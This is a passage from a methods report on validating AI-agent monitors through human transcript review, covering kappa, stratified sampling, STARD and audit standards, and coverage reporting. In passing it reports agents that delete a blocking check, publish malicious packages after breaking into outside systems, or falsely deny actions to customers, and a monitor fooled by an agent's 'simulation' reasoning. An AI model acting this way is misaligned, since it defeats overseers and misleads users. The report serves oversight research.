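The last rule, a form of adjudication, gives a total of 162, close to the true 160. The two readers would disagree on about 109 transcripts, so the process would take about 2,109 readings instead of 1,000.

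Some teams settle disagreements by discussion instead. For *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, two experts each recorded a label, the location of the evidence, and a short reason, without seeing each other's decisions or the automatic judge's prediction. They then compared records and reread the transcript until they agreed. Written reasons make this much easier, because the experts can see whether they disagree about what happened or about what the definition means.

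A team should keep each reader's original verdict when it records the agreed one. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, kept the final labels separate from those of the individual annotators. Without the original verdicts, nobody can calculate how often the readers disagreed, and every label looks equally certain.

Two readers can agree and both be wrong. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) reports 1,137 judgements by pairs of annotators about failures in groups of agents. The annotators disagreed on 105, and people settled those disagreements. People also checked 30 randomly chosen judgements from runs where the annotators had agreed on everything, and corrected two. At that rate, about 69 of the 1,032 agreed judgements would be wrong. An estimate from 30 judgements is very rough, but without this check the researchers would have counted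 every agreed judgement as correct.

Reading everything twice often takes too much time. A reasonable compromise is to give a second reader every confirmed case and a random sample of the rejected ones. Rereading the confirmed cases reduces false positives, and rereading the sample helps estimate how many real cases a single reader misses. For the 180 random flags in the example, a second reader could take the 29 confirmed cases and 40 of the 151 rejected ones, which would add 46 hours to the original 120.

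### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which two readers gave the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If each reader called 97% of transcripts harmless without opening them, they would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

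Chance agreement is the probability that both readers would give the same label, "real" or "false", if each chose at random but kept their own overall rate for each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Consider two pairs of readers who each read 100 transcripts and agree on 95.

| | Both say real | Only the first | Only the second | Both say false | Agreement | Kappa |
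|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour common | 48 | 2 | 3 | 47 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Behaviour rare | 1 | 2 | 3 | 94 | 95% | 0.26 |

In the second row, the first reader confirmed 3% of the transcripts and the second confirmed 4%. Chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.04 + 0.97 × 0.96, or 93.2%, so the readers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The low kappa is a useful warning here, because both readers confirmed only one of the six transcripts that at least one of them confirmed.

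But a low kappa does not necessarily mean that the readers are worse. The two readers in the next table always have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and they make independent mistakes.

| Share of transcripts that are real | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 16% | 89% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.03 |

As the behaviour becomes rarer, agreement between the readers rises slightly, but kappa falls almost to zero. When there are few real cases, nearly all of either reader's confirmations are mistakes, and the two readers make them on different transcripts. These readers would therefore meet a fixed standard such as "kappa must be above 0.6" on flagged transcripts but fail it on unflagged ones.

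Kappa and agreement can also move in opposite directions within one study. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, 53 transcripts had two annotators, who agreed 68% of the time on one part of the task, with a kappa of 0.27. On the other part they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

The same problem affects comparisons between people and a monitor. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security experiment, used a language model to judge whether agents had carried out harmful actions. People then judged 100 runs, drawn at random across different agent software and defences without regard to the outcome. They saw the task, the log, the final response and the files the agent had made, but not the model's verdicts.

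| | People: harmful | People: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 32 | 4 |
| Model: not harmful | 0 | 64 |

Agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.911, with a 95% interval of 0.814 to 0.979. This is strong evidence that the judge worked well in an experiment where about a third of the runs were harmful. But the judge wrongly flagged four of 68 harmless runs, or about 6%. If 0.2% of runs were harmful, as in the example, a judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of about 0.06, because about 97% of its flags would be false.

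In all four disagreements, the model judged the run harmful and people did not, so the model put the rate of harmful runs at 36% and people put it at 32%. Zhang and colleagues report that a McNemar test, which checks whether disagreements lean one way, found no evidence of a systematic difference (p = 0.125). But that is the lowest p-value four disagreements can give. It takes at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

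A team should publish the four counts behind kappa and not only kappa, so that anyone can calculate agreement, kappa, and how often the readers agreed about the transcripts that at least one of them thought were real. The team should also explain how it drew the sample, because a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts usually gives a much higher kappa than ordinary traffic would.

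### Transcripts that readers cannot decide

Some transcripts don't contain enough information for a verdict. If the form offers only "real" and "false", readers have to guess, and most will probably guess "false" because that is the more common answer. A "cannot tell" option keeps these guesses out of the results.

A reader's mistake may come from the transcript itself. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers, then used software to trace whether each wrong number had affected the agent's later work. For one model, the software could not determine this in 12 of 17 cases, because it could trace neither the wrong number nor the right one in the later steps. A human reader with the same record might do no better.

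The criteria need to explain when to use "cannot tell". For *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair software with visual interfaces, two reviewers read the same 32 runs, and many of their disagreements were about whether a step was "not observed" or "unknown". "False" should mean that the transcript covers the relevant actions and the behaviour is absent, while "cannot tell" should mean that the evidence is missing or fits both answers. Readers should also record why they could not decide, because a broken log needs a different remedy from an unclear definition.

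After adjudication, the team should calculate the share of real flags twice, counting the undecided transcripts first as all false and then as all real. Suppose that, of the 180 random flags, readers confirm 24, reject 146 and cannot decide on ten. The share is then between 24 and 34 of 180, or 13% to 19%. To also allow for sampling error, the team can take the lower end of the interval for 24 and the upper end of the interval for 34, which gives 9% to 25%.

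Leaving out the ten undecided transcripts would give a single figure of 14%, but this assumes that they are real as often as the rest. That assumption may well be wrong, since a careful agent that hides its actions will produce more undecidable transcripts than an honest one.

Undecided cases can also be concentrated in one group. For *Hippo* (2026), two people read 200 runs in which web agents had passed their tasks. A language model had marked 100 of these as passing by luck and the other 100 as genuine. The comparison with the model included only the 194 runs on which both readers agreed on a clear verdict. All six excluded runs came from the "lucky" group. The readers confirmed 86 of the other 94 "lucky" runs, a precision of 91%. With the six included, the precision could be anywhere between 86% and 92%.

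### Reading only part of the transcript

Reading only an agent's messages saves time, but those messages may not match what it did. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four language models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. A program checked every action in 3,120 conversations against the bank's rules and found violations in 287 of the conversations.

In 26% of the violations, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had taken an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, a customer asked to withdraw from a loan after the deadline, and the agent processed the withdrawal but then told the customer it could not do so because the deadline had passed. Someone reading only the conversation would record a correct refusal. Readers who believed these messages could have a sensitivity of at most 74%, however carefully they read.

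Huyut treats the 26% as approximate because the customer's second message was scripted and assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the false denials. Huyut checked 100 conversations by hand, 50 that at least one judge had marked as misreporting the agent's actions and 50 that neither had, without knowing the model, the software around it, or the judges' labels. On false denials, kappa between Huyut and the two judges was 0.81 and 0.92.

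Nine of Huyut's own labels were also wrong because the coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run. After the corrections, kappa was 0.75 and 0.90 for agents that claimed actions they had not taken. For a third category, messages that misrepresented the status of a request in some other way, kappa was 0.09 or lower, and Huyut did not interpret the results. All these comparisons depend on one human reader.

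Readers should see the messages, the tool calls and their results, and any checks that other software ran. Short excerpts can also mislead them. A command to delete files may look like sabotage if the excerpt leaves out the user's request for it 50 messages earlier.

### Relying on AI summaries

When a reviewer reads an AI system's summary of a transcript, the system's mistakes add to the reviewer's own. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the transcripts and select a small number of passages for people to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

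Some errors went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the work by hand but found the passages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context, so they had to place substantial trust in the agents.

The summaries may also have been biased. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators worried that this made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their coordination more impressive than it was. A reader who sees only such a summary may reject a real case because the summary repeats the agent's justification. Giving the same summary to a second reader would not correct this error.

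About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no specific case of lying but could not rule out that the model had deliberately given a misleading picture. In its June progress report, METR (2026) summarised earlier findings that AI agents did much worse on work requiring strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary than on work whose results are easy to verify. Deciding whether an agent intended to deceive someone is closer to the first kind of work.

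The investigators think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but they also say nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. For a large set of transcripts, the realistic choice is often between AI-assisted review and leaving most of it unreviewed.

A team can measure what the summaries miss by reading some transcripts in full. Suppose 20 of the 180 random flags appear real from their AI summaries. The reader then reads those 20 transcripts in full, along with a random 40 of the other 160. If 18 of the 20 and three of the 40 are real, each of those three counts as four, because the 40 are a quarter of the 160. The estimate is 18 + 3 × 4 = 30 real flags out of 180, or 17%, compared with 11% from the summaries alone. The full readings take 40 hours instead of 120. The estimate is less precise than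 one from reading all 180, but it doesn't depend on the summaries being accurate.

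## Existing reporting rules in AI and other fields

Researchers testing a new medical scan can rarely confirm every result, and auditors can't inspect every invoice, so both professions have written rules for checking only some of the cases. The medical rules cover what researchers should report, while the accounting rules cover how auditors should choose and evaluate a sample. A review of agent transcripts needs both kinds of rule, but existing AI guidance covers only part of each.

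### Diagnostic tests

STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with the best available way of establishing who has a disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should report so that readers can judge how biased the results might be and where they apply. For agent transcripts, the monitor corresponds to the medical test, and the human reviewers' verdict to the diagnosis it is compared with. Nine of the items matter most when people have checked only some of the cases.

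| STARD item | What the study should report | Equivalent in a transcript review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series | How the team chose the transcripts it read |
| 12a | The cut-off for a positive result, and whether the researchers set it in advance | The monitor's threshold, and when the team set it |
| 13b | Whether the people making the definitive diagnosis knew the test result | Whether readers saw the monitor's verdict |
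| 15 | How the researchers handled indeterminate results | What the team did with transcripts it could not decide on |
| 16 | How they handled missing data | What the team did about unread transcripts and broken logs |
| 18 | The intended sample size and the reason for it | The planned number of readings and the reason for it |
| 19 | The flow of participants through the study, in a diagram | How many transcripts the team logged, scanned, flagged, drew and read |
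| 23 | A table of test results against diagnoses | The four counts of flagged and unflagged, real and false |
| 24 | Estimates of accuracy, with their precision | Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals |

The flow diagram is the most useful of these for a partial review. In the example, it would start with 100,000 transcripts and divide them into 1,000 flagged and 99,000 unflagged. It would then show how many transcripts in each group people read, and how many they confirmed, rejected or could not decide on. A reader could see at once whether the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity used only flagged transcripts.

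Bossuyt and colleagues added item 18, the intended sample size and how it was determined, to the STARD guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies in 2015. They did so because readers want to know how precise a study was meant to be and whether it recruited as many people as planned. In transcript review, reporting the intended sample size would also expose whether a team stopped reading early because it liked the result.

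STARD sets requirements for how a study is reported, not how it is designed. A reviewer who hand-picked 40 flags could satisfy item 9 by calling them a convenience series. This disclosure would still help, because readers would know not to treat the result as a rate.

The original 2003 checklist had a modest effect, with Bossuyt and colleagues citing a mean gain of 1.4 items per study (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). Making the checklist compulsory may do more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* compares articles in the journal *Radiology* from before and after it required STARD. The share that reported whether their participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 22 of 39 articles (56%) in 2015 to 25 of 27 (93%) in 2019. For some items the improvement was small. The share that reported where and when the researchers had found their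 participants rose only from 56% to 63%. Other things may also have changed in those four years.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist to medical tests that use AI. The project's protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific reporting rules, which made the studies hard to judge or compare. Research on agent monitors is in much the same position now, but STARD-AI is a guideline for medical diagnosis.

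### Audit sampling

International Standard on Auditing 530 is meant to give auditors a reasonable basis for drawing conclusions about a whole set of records from a sample. The Irish regulator, IAASA, publishes its own edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The American counterpart is *AS 2315* from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

Auditors have to check that the list they sample from is appropriate for what they are testing. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, and suggests sampling shipping documents instead. Likewise, reviewers who want to know what a monitor missed have to read unflagged transcripts, as in an elusion test, or consult a separate record, such as the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

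Every item on the list must have a chance of selection, but auditors don't have to know what that chance is. Both standards accept haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system. IAASA tells auditors using this method to avoid conscious bias, and does not allow it for statistical sampling. Transcript reviewers should not use haphazard selection, because an unconscious preference can distort the rate they report.

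Under both standards, the sample size depends on the error rate the auditor could tolerate, the rate the auditor expects, and the acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion. Both treat population size as almost irrelevant unless the population is small. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor can tolerate an error rate of 5% and tests 60 items. Finding no errors may be enough to accept that the true rate is no higher than 5%, but finding two or more may not be. The formulas for transcripts give matching results, with a 95% upper limit on the error rate of 4.9% for no errors in 60 and about 10% for two.

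Auditors must then project the errors they find onto the whole population. If an auditor examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, the projected overstatement is $60,000. An auditor who has divided the list into strata projects the errors in each stratum separately, then adds the results to the errors from any items examined in full. Weighting a stratified sample of transcripts uses the same calculation.

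IAASA also allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that the error does not represent the rest. Suppose a team reads 600 unflagged transcripts and finds one real case, which gives an estimate of 165 missed cases. Under IAASA's rule, the team would need further evidence before calling that case a fluke and leaving it out. A wide interval is a better way to show how uncertain the estimate is.

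If auditors can't examine an item, for example because the documents are lost, IAASA requires them to count it as an error. This is cautious in auditing, where an error always counts against the company's accounts. In a transcript review, the cautious choice depends on the claim. A team claiming that misconduct is rare should count undecided transcripts as misconduct, while a team claiming that its monitor is precise should count them as false alarms.

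Neither standard requires auditors to publish how they drew the sample or how large it was. Readers of a company's accounts see the auditor's opinion and rely on regulators to inspect the work behind it. Few transcript reviews are inspected this way, so their readers need these details in the report.

### Where agents differ from patients and invoices

Unlike a tumour being scanned, an agent may change its behaviour if it knows what a monitor looks for, or if its training rewarded it for avoiding flags. In Transluce's study of coding sessions, one agent deleted the trigger for an automatic check that had blocked it. A monitor's sensitivity measured on one model may therefore overstate its sensitivity on the next, even if the monitor has not changed. Medicine has a milder form of this problem. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present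 and which tests they have already had.

Auditing is a closer parallel to agent review, since people who commit fraud also adapt to checks. IAASA warns auditors against predictable choices when sampling, such as always avoiding the first entry on a page, and notes that errors with a common feature may be intentional. The PCAOB expects auditors to inquire more broadly when they discover fraud than when they discover a mistake. A team that catches an agent concealing its actions should also broaden its inquiry, because the agent may have hidden other cases from the readers, and a rate projected from the sample would not include those.

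STARD also depends on a reference standard, which Bossuyt and colleagues define as the best available method for establishing that the condition is present. When a biopsy is the reference standard for a scan, it gives information that the scan does not. For agents, the best available method is usually a person reading the same transcript as the monitor, with the same gaps in the log. Readers may also disagree about what counts as deception. A monitor's "sensitivity" is then its agreement with particular readers using particular criteria, and other readers might have produced a different figure. Financial auditors can often check the books against outside evidence, such as a customer's later payment. Reviewers of agents should likewise check transcripts against network logs or file histories when these exist.

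Finally, auditors can add up the monetary value of errors and compare the total with the largest misstatement they would tolerate. Misconduct has no common unit. A team might tolerate 50 exaggerated progress reports but not one break-in at another company, so it needs a separate limit for each behaviour. If the limit is zero, a sample can never show that the agents met it.

### The seven-step guide to log analysis

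The most detailed AI guidance on checking monitors is *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, published in April 2026 by Dubois and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, RAND and other organisations. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build a monitor, validate it, and use the results. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI's contribution to that paper came from its own searches for cheating.

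To validate a monitor, Dubois and colleagues recommend running it first and then drawing a stratified sample of its results that covers passed and failed tasks, cases near the threshold, and every category the monitor can assign. If the monitor reports only positive detections, people should also read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. Ideally, readers should know neither the monitor's verdict nor the result the researcher expects. One careful reader may be enough for objective features, but subjective ones such as harmfulness need several.

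This is good advice that covers the main sources of bias in a validation set. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a shorter summary for users of the institute's software, keeps the advice about several readers but leaves out stratification, unflagged transcripts and blinding. The full guide does not include advice to weight the results, although weighting made a large difference in Mohl and colleagues' test of scanners.

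Dubois and colleagues illustrate the steps with a monitor for refusals. They removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts, and decided to validate 25% of their data. They say the percentage was challenging to choose and that they based it on METR's MALT, where people had checked about a quarter of the transcripts.

The numbers in the example are inconsistent. A quarter of 1,247 is about 312, but the guide gives results for 400 transcripts, which is 32%. The guide first describes the test as 40 puzzles with ten runs each, which also makes 400, so the validation set may have come from those runs. The guide also names GPT-5 as the monitor's model in one sentence and gives the accuracy of Sonnet 4 in the next. A STARD flow diagram would have made these points clear.

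The monitor assigned the right label 99.0% of the time. With 400 randomly drawn transcripts, the 95% interval would be about 97.5% to 99.6%, but the guide gives no interval. After seeing the results, the researchers changed the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the monitor on the same validation set again. The second test will tend to overstate the monitor's accuracy, because the researchers had already used that set to revise the definition. A team that wants an unbiased final figure should set aside some labelled transcripts until the definition is settled.

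25% is a poor rule for other teams because any fixed percentage gives too few readings for a small set and too many for a large one. Dubois and colleagues do not present it as a rule, and they list the right sample size among the field's open questions. A team can calculate the sample size if it can state its claim, its margin of error and the rate it expects. It is harder to decide what margin is good enough and to guess how common a behaviour is before anyone has looked.

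### Checklists and codes for AI evaluations

Other AI documents deal mainly with tests of what models can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It recommends validating automatic scores against human judgements on a "representative sample". It does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Its advice is compatible with the stratified sampling that Dubois and colleagues recommend. A stratified sample contains more rare cases than a representative one, but with weighting it can still represent the whole set.

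The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC) helps developers find flaws in tests of agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks on one customer-service benchmark. If a language model judges the results, the checklist requires evidence of its accuracy, its consistency and its agreement with people. The checklist also tells developers to inspect outliers in pilot runs. For example, agents that succeed only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. Inspecting outliers is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are because outliers are not a representative sample.

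Zhu and colleagues scored ten benchmarks, giving one point or none for each check. A benchmark could therefore earn the same point whether its judge was compared with people on ten cases or 1,000. None of the checks on tasks and outcomes requires developers to state how many transcripts people read or how they chose them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 criteria for how companies should describe tests of chemical and biological capabilities in their reports on new models. The report should include an example question and response. If people grade the answers, it should describe the graders, the grading process and how far the graders agreed. If a model grades them, it should state whether anyone compared that model with human graders or other automatic graders.

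An example helps readers understand a test, but a company can choose a flattering one. STREAM's criteria do not cover how many transcripts people read, how they selected them, or whether they read any that an automatic grader had passed. This is partly because STREAM deals with benchmark scores, not monitors that search for misconduct.

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest in STREAM that the company give them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations. The same arrangement would suit transcripts that contain private data or working attacks, and it would give readers some of the assurance that audit regulators provide.

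The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, as the people who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain on a Future of Life Institute website. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. These companies send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, describing how they ran and scored their evaluations.

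The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and for agents these can be transcripts. The company must also include any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks. Random selection stops companies from showing only their best examples, but five transcripts provide very little information about rare behaviour. If none of the five contains the behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still 45%. At the example's prevalence of 0.2%, five random transcripts have only about a 1% chance of including a real case.

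The chapter's list of contents for the report omits how many transcripts the company's own staff read, how they chose them, and what they concluded. However, companies that sign the Code accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art. If the kind of validation Dubois and colleagues recommend became standard practice, the AI Office might come to expect it, but that expectation would be a weaker guarantee than a written requirement.

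### What each document covers

In the table, "disclose" means authors should report the item, and "do" means the document requires the work or sets the method but doesn't require authors to publish the details. "Advised" means the document recommends the work, and "omitted" means it has no such rule. The ABC column covers ABC's checks on tasks and outcomes, and the EU column covers the contents of the model report. Only STARD requires authors to disclose how many cases there were and how many of them people checked.

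| Item | STARD 2015 | ISA 530 and AS 2315 | Dubois and colleagues | STREAM | ABC | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the team selected cases | Disclose | Do | Advised: stratified | Omitted | Omitted | Do: random |
| Reason for the sample size | Disclose | Do | Left as an open question | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted; minimum of five |
| How many cases people checked, and out of how many | Disclose | Do | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
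| Check of cases that were not flagged | Disclose | Do: sample a source that includes them | Advised | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Whether readers knew the monitor's verdict | Disclose | Omitted | Advised: blind readers | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Treatment of undecided or missing cases | Disclose | Do | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Agreement between human readers | Omitted | Omitted | Advised | Disclose | Omitted | Omitted |
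| Comparison of the automatic verdicts with people's | Disclose | Not applicable | Advised | Disclose whether anyone made one | Disclose | Omitted |
| Projection from the sample to the full set | Omitted | Do | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Sample transcripts | Omitted | Not applicable | Omitted | Disclose: one example | Omitted | Disclose to the AI Office: at least five |

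## How to report review coverage

Review coverage is the share of a stated set of transcripts that people read. To interpret it, a reader needs eight counts: the runs the agents produced, the runs the organisation logged, the transcripts the monitor scanned and flagged, and the transcripts the team sampled, read, decided on and confirmed. Transcripts can drop out between any two steps, and the counts show where.

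The table gives the counts for the example, combining the stratified sample of 250 flags with the random sample of 600 unflagged transcripts from the elusion test. It also includes five lower-scoring flags that the readers could not decide on and the 10,000 unlogged runs, which the organisation knows about because its scheduling software counted 110,000 starts.

| Step | High-scoring flags | Lower-scoring flags | Unflagged | Total |
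|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | | | | 110,000 |
| Logged | | | | 100,000 |
| Scanned | 100 | 900 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Drawn | 100 | 150 | 600 | 850 |
| Read in full | 100 | 150 | 600 | 850 |
| Decided | 100 | 145 | 600 | 845 |
| Confirmed | 70 | 15 | 0 | 85 |

A report that counts only from the flags onward can miss a large gap earlier in the process. Anthropic had raw transcripts of 133 million human-feedback exchanges, but the setting that turned off blocking also kept flagged traffic out of every review queue, according to The Next Web. The number of flags from that traffic would have been zero, which readers could mistake for good news unless the report also gave the number of exchanges scanned.

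### What "we reviewed the flagged transcripts" leaves out

A team could write "we reviewed the flagged transcripts" whether it read all 1,000 from start to finish, read 40 that it picked by hand, or read a language model's summaries.

The word "reviewed" can describe transcripts that no person read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to "reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs". The review began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. At 40 minutes a transcript, people would have needed about 94,000 hours, so software must have done nearly all of it. METR also writes that it reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, but its report makes clear that AI agents did most of the reading.

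Replacing the word with a percentage helps less than it seems to. The team in the example has read 25% of the flags, but it could have reached that figure in very different ways.

| How the team divides 250 readings | Coverage of the flags | Confirmed, on average | Share of the read flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 high-scoring, 225 lower-scoring | 25% | 40 | 16% |
| 100 high-scoring, 150 lower-scoring | 25% | 85 | 34% |
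| None high-scoring, 250 lower-scoring | 25% | 25 | 10% |

The true precision is 16% in every row, so the team should report coverage for each stratum. In the example, coverage is 100% for the high-scoring flags, 16.7% for the lower-scoring flags and 0.6% for the unflagged transcripts.

Coverage also depends on how much of each transcript people read. Suppose the readers open all 250 flags but stop after the first 2,000 of each transcript's 10,000 words. They have opened 25% of the flagged transcripts but read 5% of the words in all flagged transcripts. If each real case is visible in only one passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript, they would confirm about 17 of the 85 cases.

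Serious conduct can come late in a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions. The agent decided within the first 70 actions to upload a malicious software package, but it spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed. Only after about action 1,400 did it publish a package that real machines installed. A reviewer who read only the first two-thirds of the transcript would have seen the agent attempting an attack but would have missed that it succeeded.

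### A minimum report

The table below lists what a team should publish about a review, with entries for the example. The dates, scores and version numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Frame and dates | All agent runs logged from 1 January to 30 June 2026, one transcript per run. Another 10,000 runs left no log. |
| Monitor | Version 3, which reads messages, reasoning and tool calls. It flags scores of 0.6 or more. The team fixed the version and threshold before the scan. |
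| Counts at each step | 110,000 produced, 100,000 logged, 100,000 scanned, 1,000 flagged, 850 drawn, 850 read, 845 decided, 85 confirmed. |
| Selection method and seed | Every flag scoring 0.9 or more. Simple random samples of the other flags and of the unflagged transcripts, with seed 48213. |
| Number read per stratum | 100 of 100 high-scoring flags, 150 of 900 lower-scoring flags, 600 of 99,000 unflagged transcripts. |
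| Reading depth | The whole transcript, including tool results. Readers used no AI summaries. |
| Readers and blinding | Two people read each flagged transcript and one read each unflagged transcript, in mixed order and without seeing scores. A third person judged disagreements and undecided cases. |
| Agreement | On the 250 flags, both readers said real for 78, only the first for 9, only the second for 8, and neither for 150. At least one could not tell for 5. Kappa is 0.85 without those 5. |
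| Undecided cases | Five lower-scoring flags, all with tool results missing from the log. |
| Weighted estimate | 160 real flags if all five undecided cases are false, and 190 if all are real. The 95% intervals together run from 120 to 235, or 12% to 23.5% of flags. |
| Unflagged sample | No cases in 600. The 95% upper limit is 0.5%, or about 495 missed cases. |
| Changes after seeing results | None. The team tested its criteria on 20 of the previous year's transcripts and revised them before the draw. |
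| Claim supported | At least 85 logged runs contain the behaviour, and between 12% and 23.5% of the flags are real. The monitor may have missed up to about 495 cases. The review supports no claim about the unlogged runs. |

Anyone can check most of these entries against one another. For example, the two readers agreed that 78 flags were real, so the third person must have confirmed seven of the 17 disagreements to reach 85. Anyone can also calculate figures the team left out. If 120 of the flags are real and the monitor missed 495 cases, its sensitivity is about 20%.

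Every item needs an entry, even if the team did no work on it. A team that read no unflagged transcripts should write "none", because readers may otherwise assume that someone checked them.

The monitor's entry should state which parts of the transcript it reads, because this can determine whether the monitor works. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, in which the agent kept reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted this reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. Readers could not have learned this from a report that named the monitor's model and threshold but not its input.

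The entry for changes should cover any new definition, threshold, stopping point or verdict that the team adopted after seeing results. Many such changes are improvements, but readers still need to know about them.

### Three claims rewritten

On the left are sentences a team might write about the example, and on the right are versions limited to what the sample supports.

| Weak claim | Supported claim |
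|---|---|
| "We reviewed the flagged transcripts." | "People read all 100 high-scoring flagged transcripts and a random 150 of the 900 lower-scoring ones, each in full. Nobody read the other 750." |
| "A third of the flags we reviewed were real." | "We estimate that 16% to 19% of the 1,000 flags are real, depending on five transcripts we could not decide on. With sampling error, the range is 12% to 23.5%." |
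| "No confirmed cases were found among the unflagged transcripts." | "Readers found no cases in a random 600 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts. If they recognise every case, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of unflagged transcripts, or about 495, contain the behaviour." |

"No confirmed cases were found" is the weakest of these, because it would be true even if nobody had read any transcripts, or if reviewers had found 20 suspicious ones that nobody had checked yet. Reporting how many transcripts were read and how many are still undecided rules out both possibilities.

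If the same words described the 40 flags that a reviewer picked by hand, they would need a different replacement. The reviewer could write: "One person chose 40 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts by hand and judged all 40 to be false positives. The other 960 are unread, and this review gives no estimate of how many are real."

The supported claims are longer, and a summary may have room for only one number. In that case, the best choice is the estimate with its range, with the table of counts close by. Shortening "no cases in a random 600" to "no cases" changes the claim from one about 600 transcripts to one about 99,000.

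### Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for agents that had broken into outside systems is the largest transcript review described here. Anthropic's account of the search gives several of the counts in the chain, and The Next Web calls it "unusually specific for a corporate disclosure".

Anthropic's July scan covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic first described the 141,006 as the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. A scan of that set found a fourth incident, from January. Because of the missed set, by September Anthropic described the 141,006 as the runs in which it had believed Claude could have obtained access.

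Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

| Step | July scan | Wider scan |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | Not given | Not given |
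| Logged | Not given | Not given |
| Scanned | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Flagged by the search for addresses | Not applicable | 9.2 million |
| Flagged by Claude | Not given | Not given |
| Drawn for people to read | Not given | Not given |
| Read by people | Not given | Not given |
| Decided | Not given | Not given |
| Confirmed | 3 incidents in 6 runs | 4 incidents in 7 runs |

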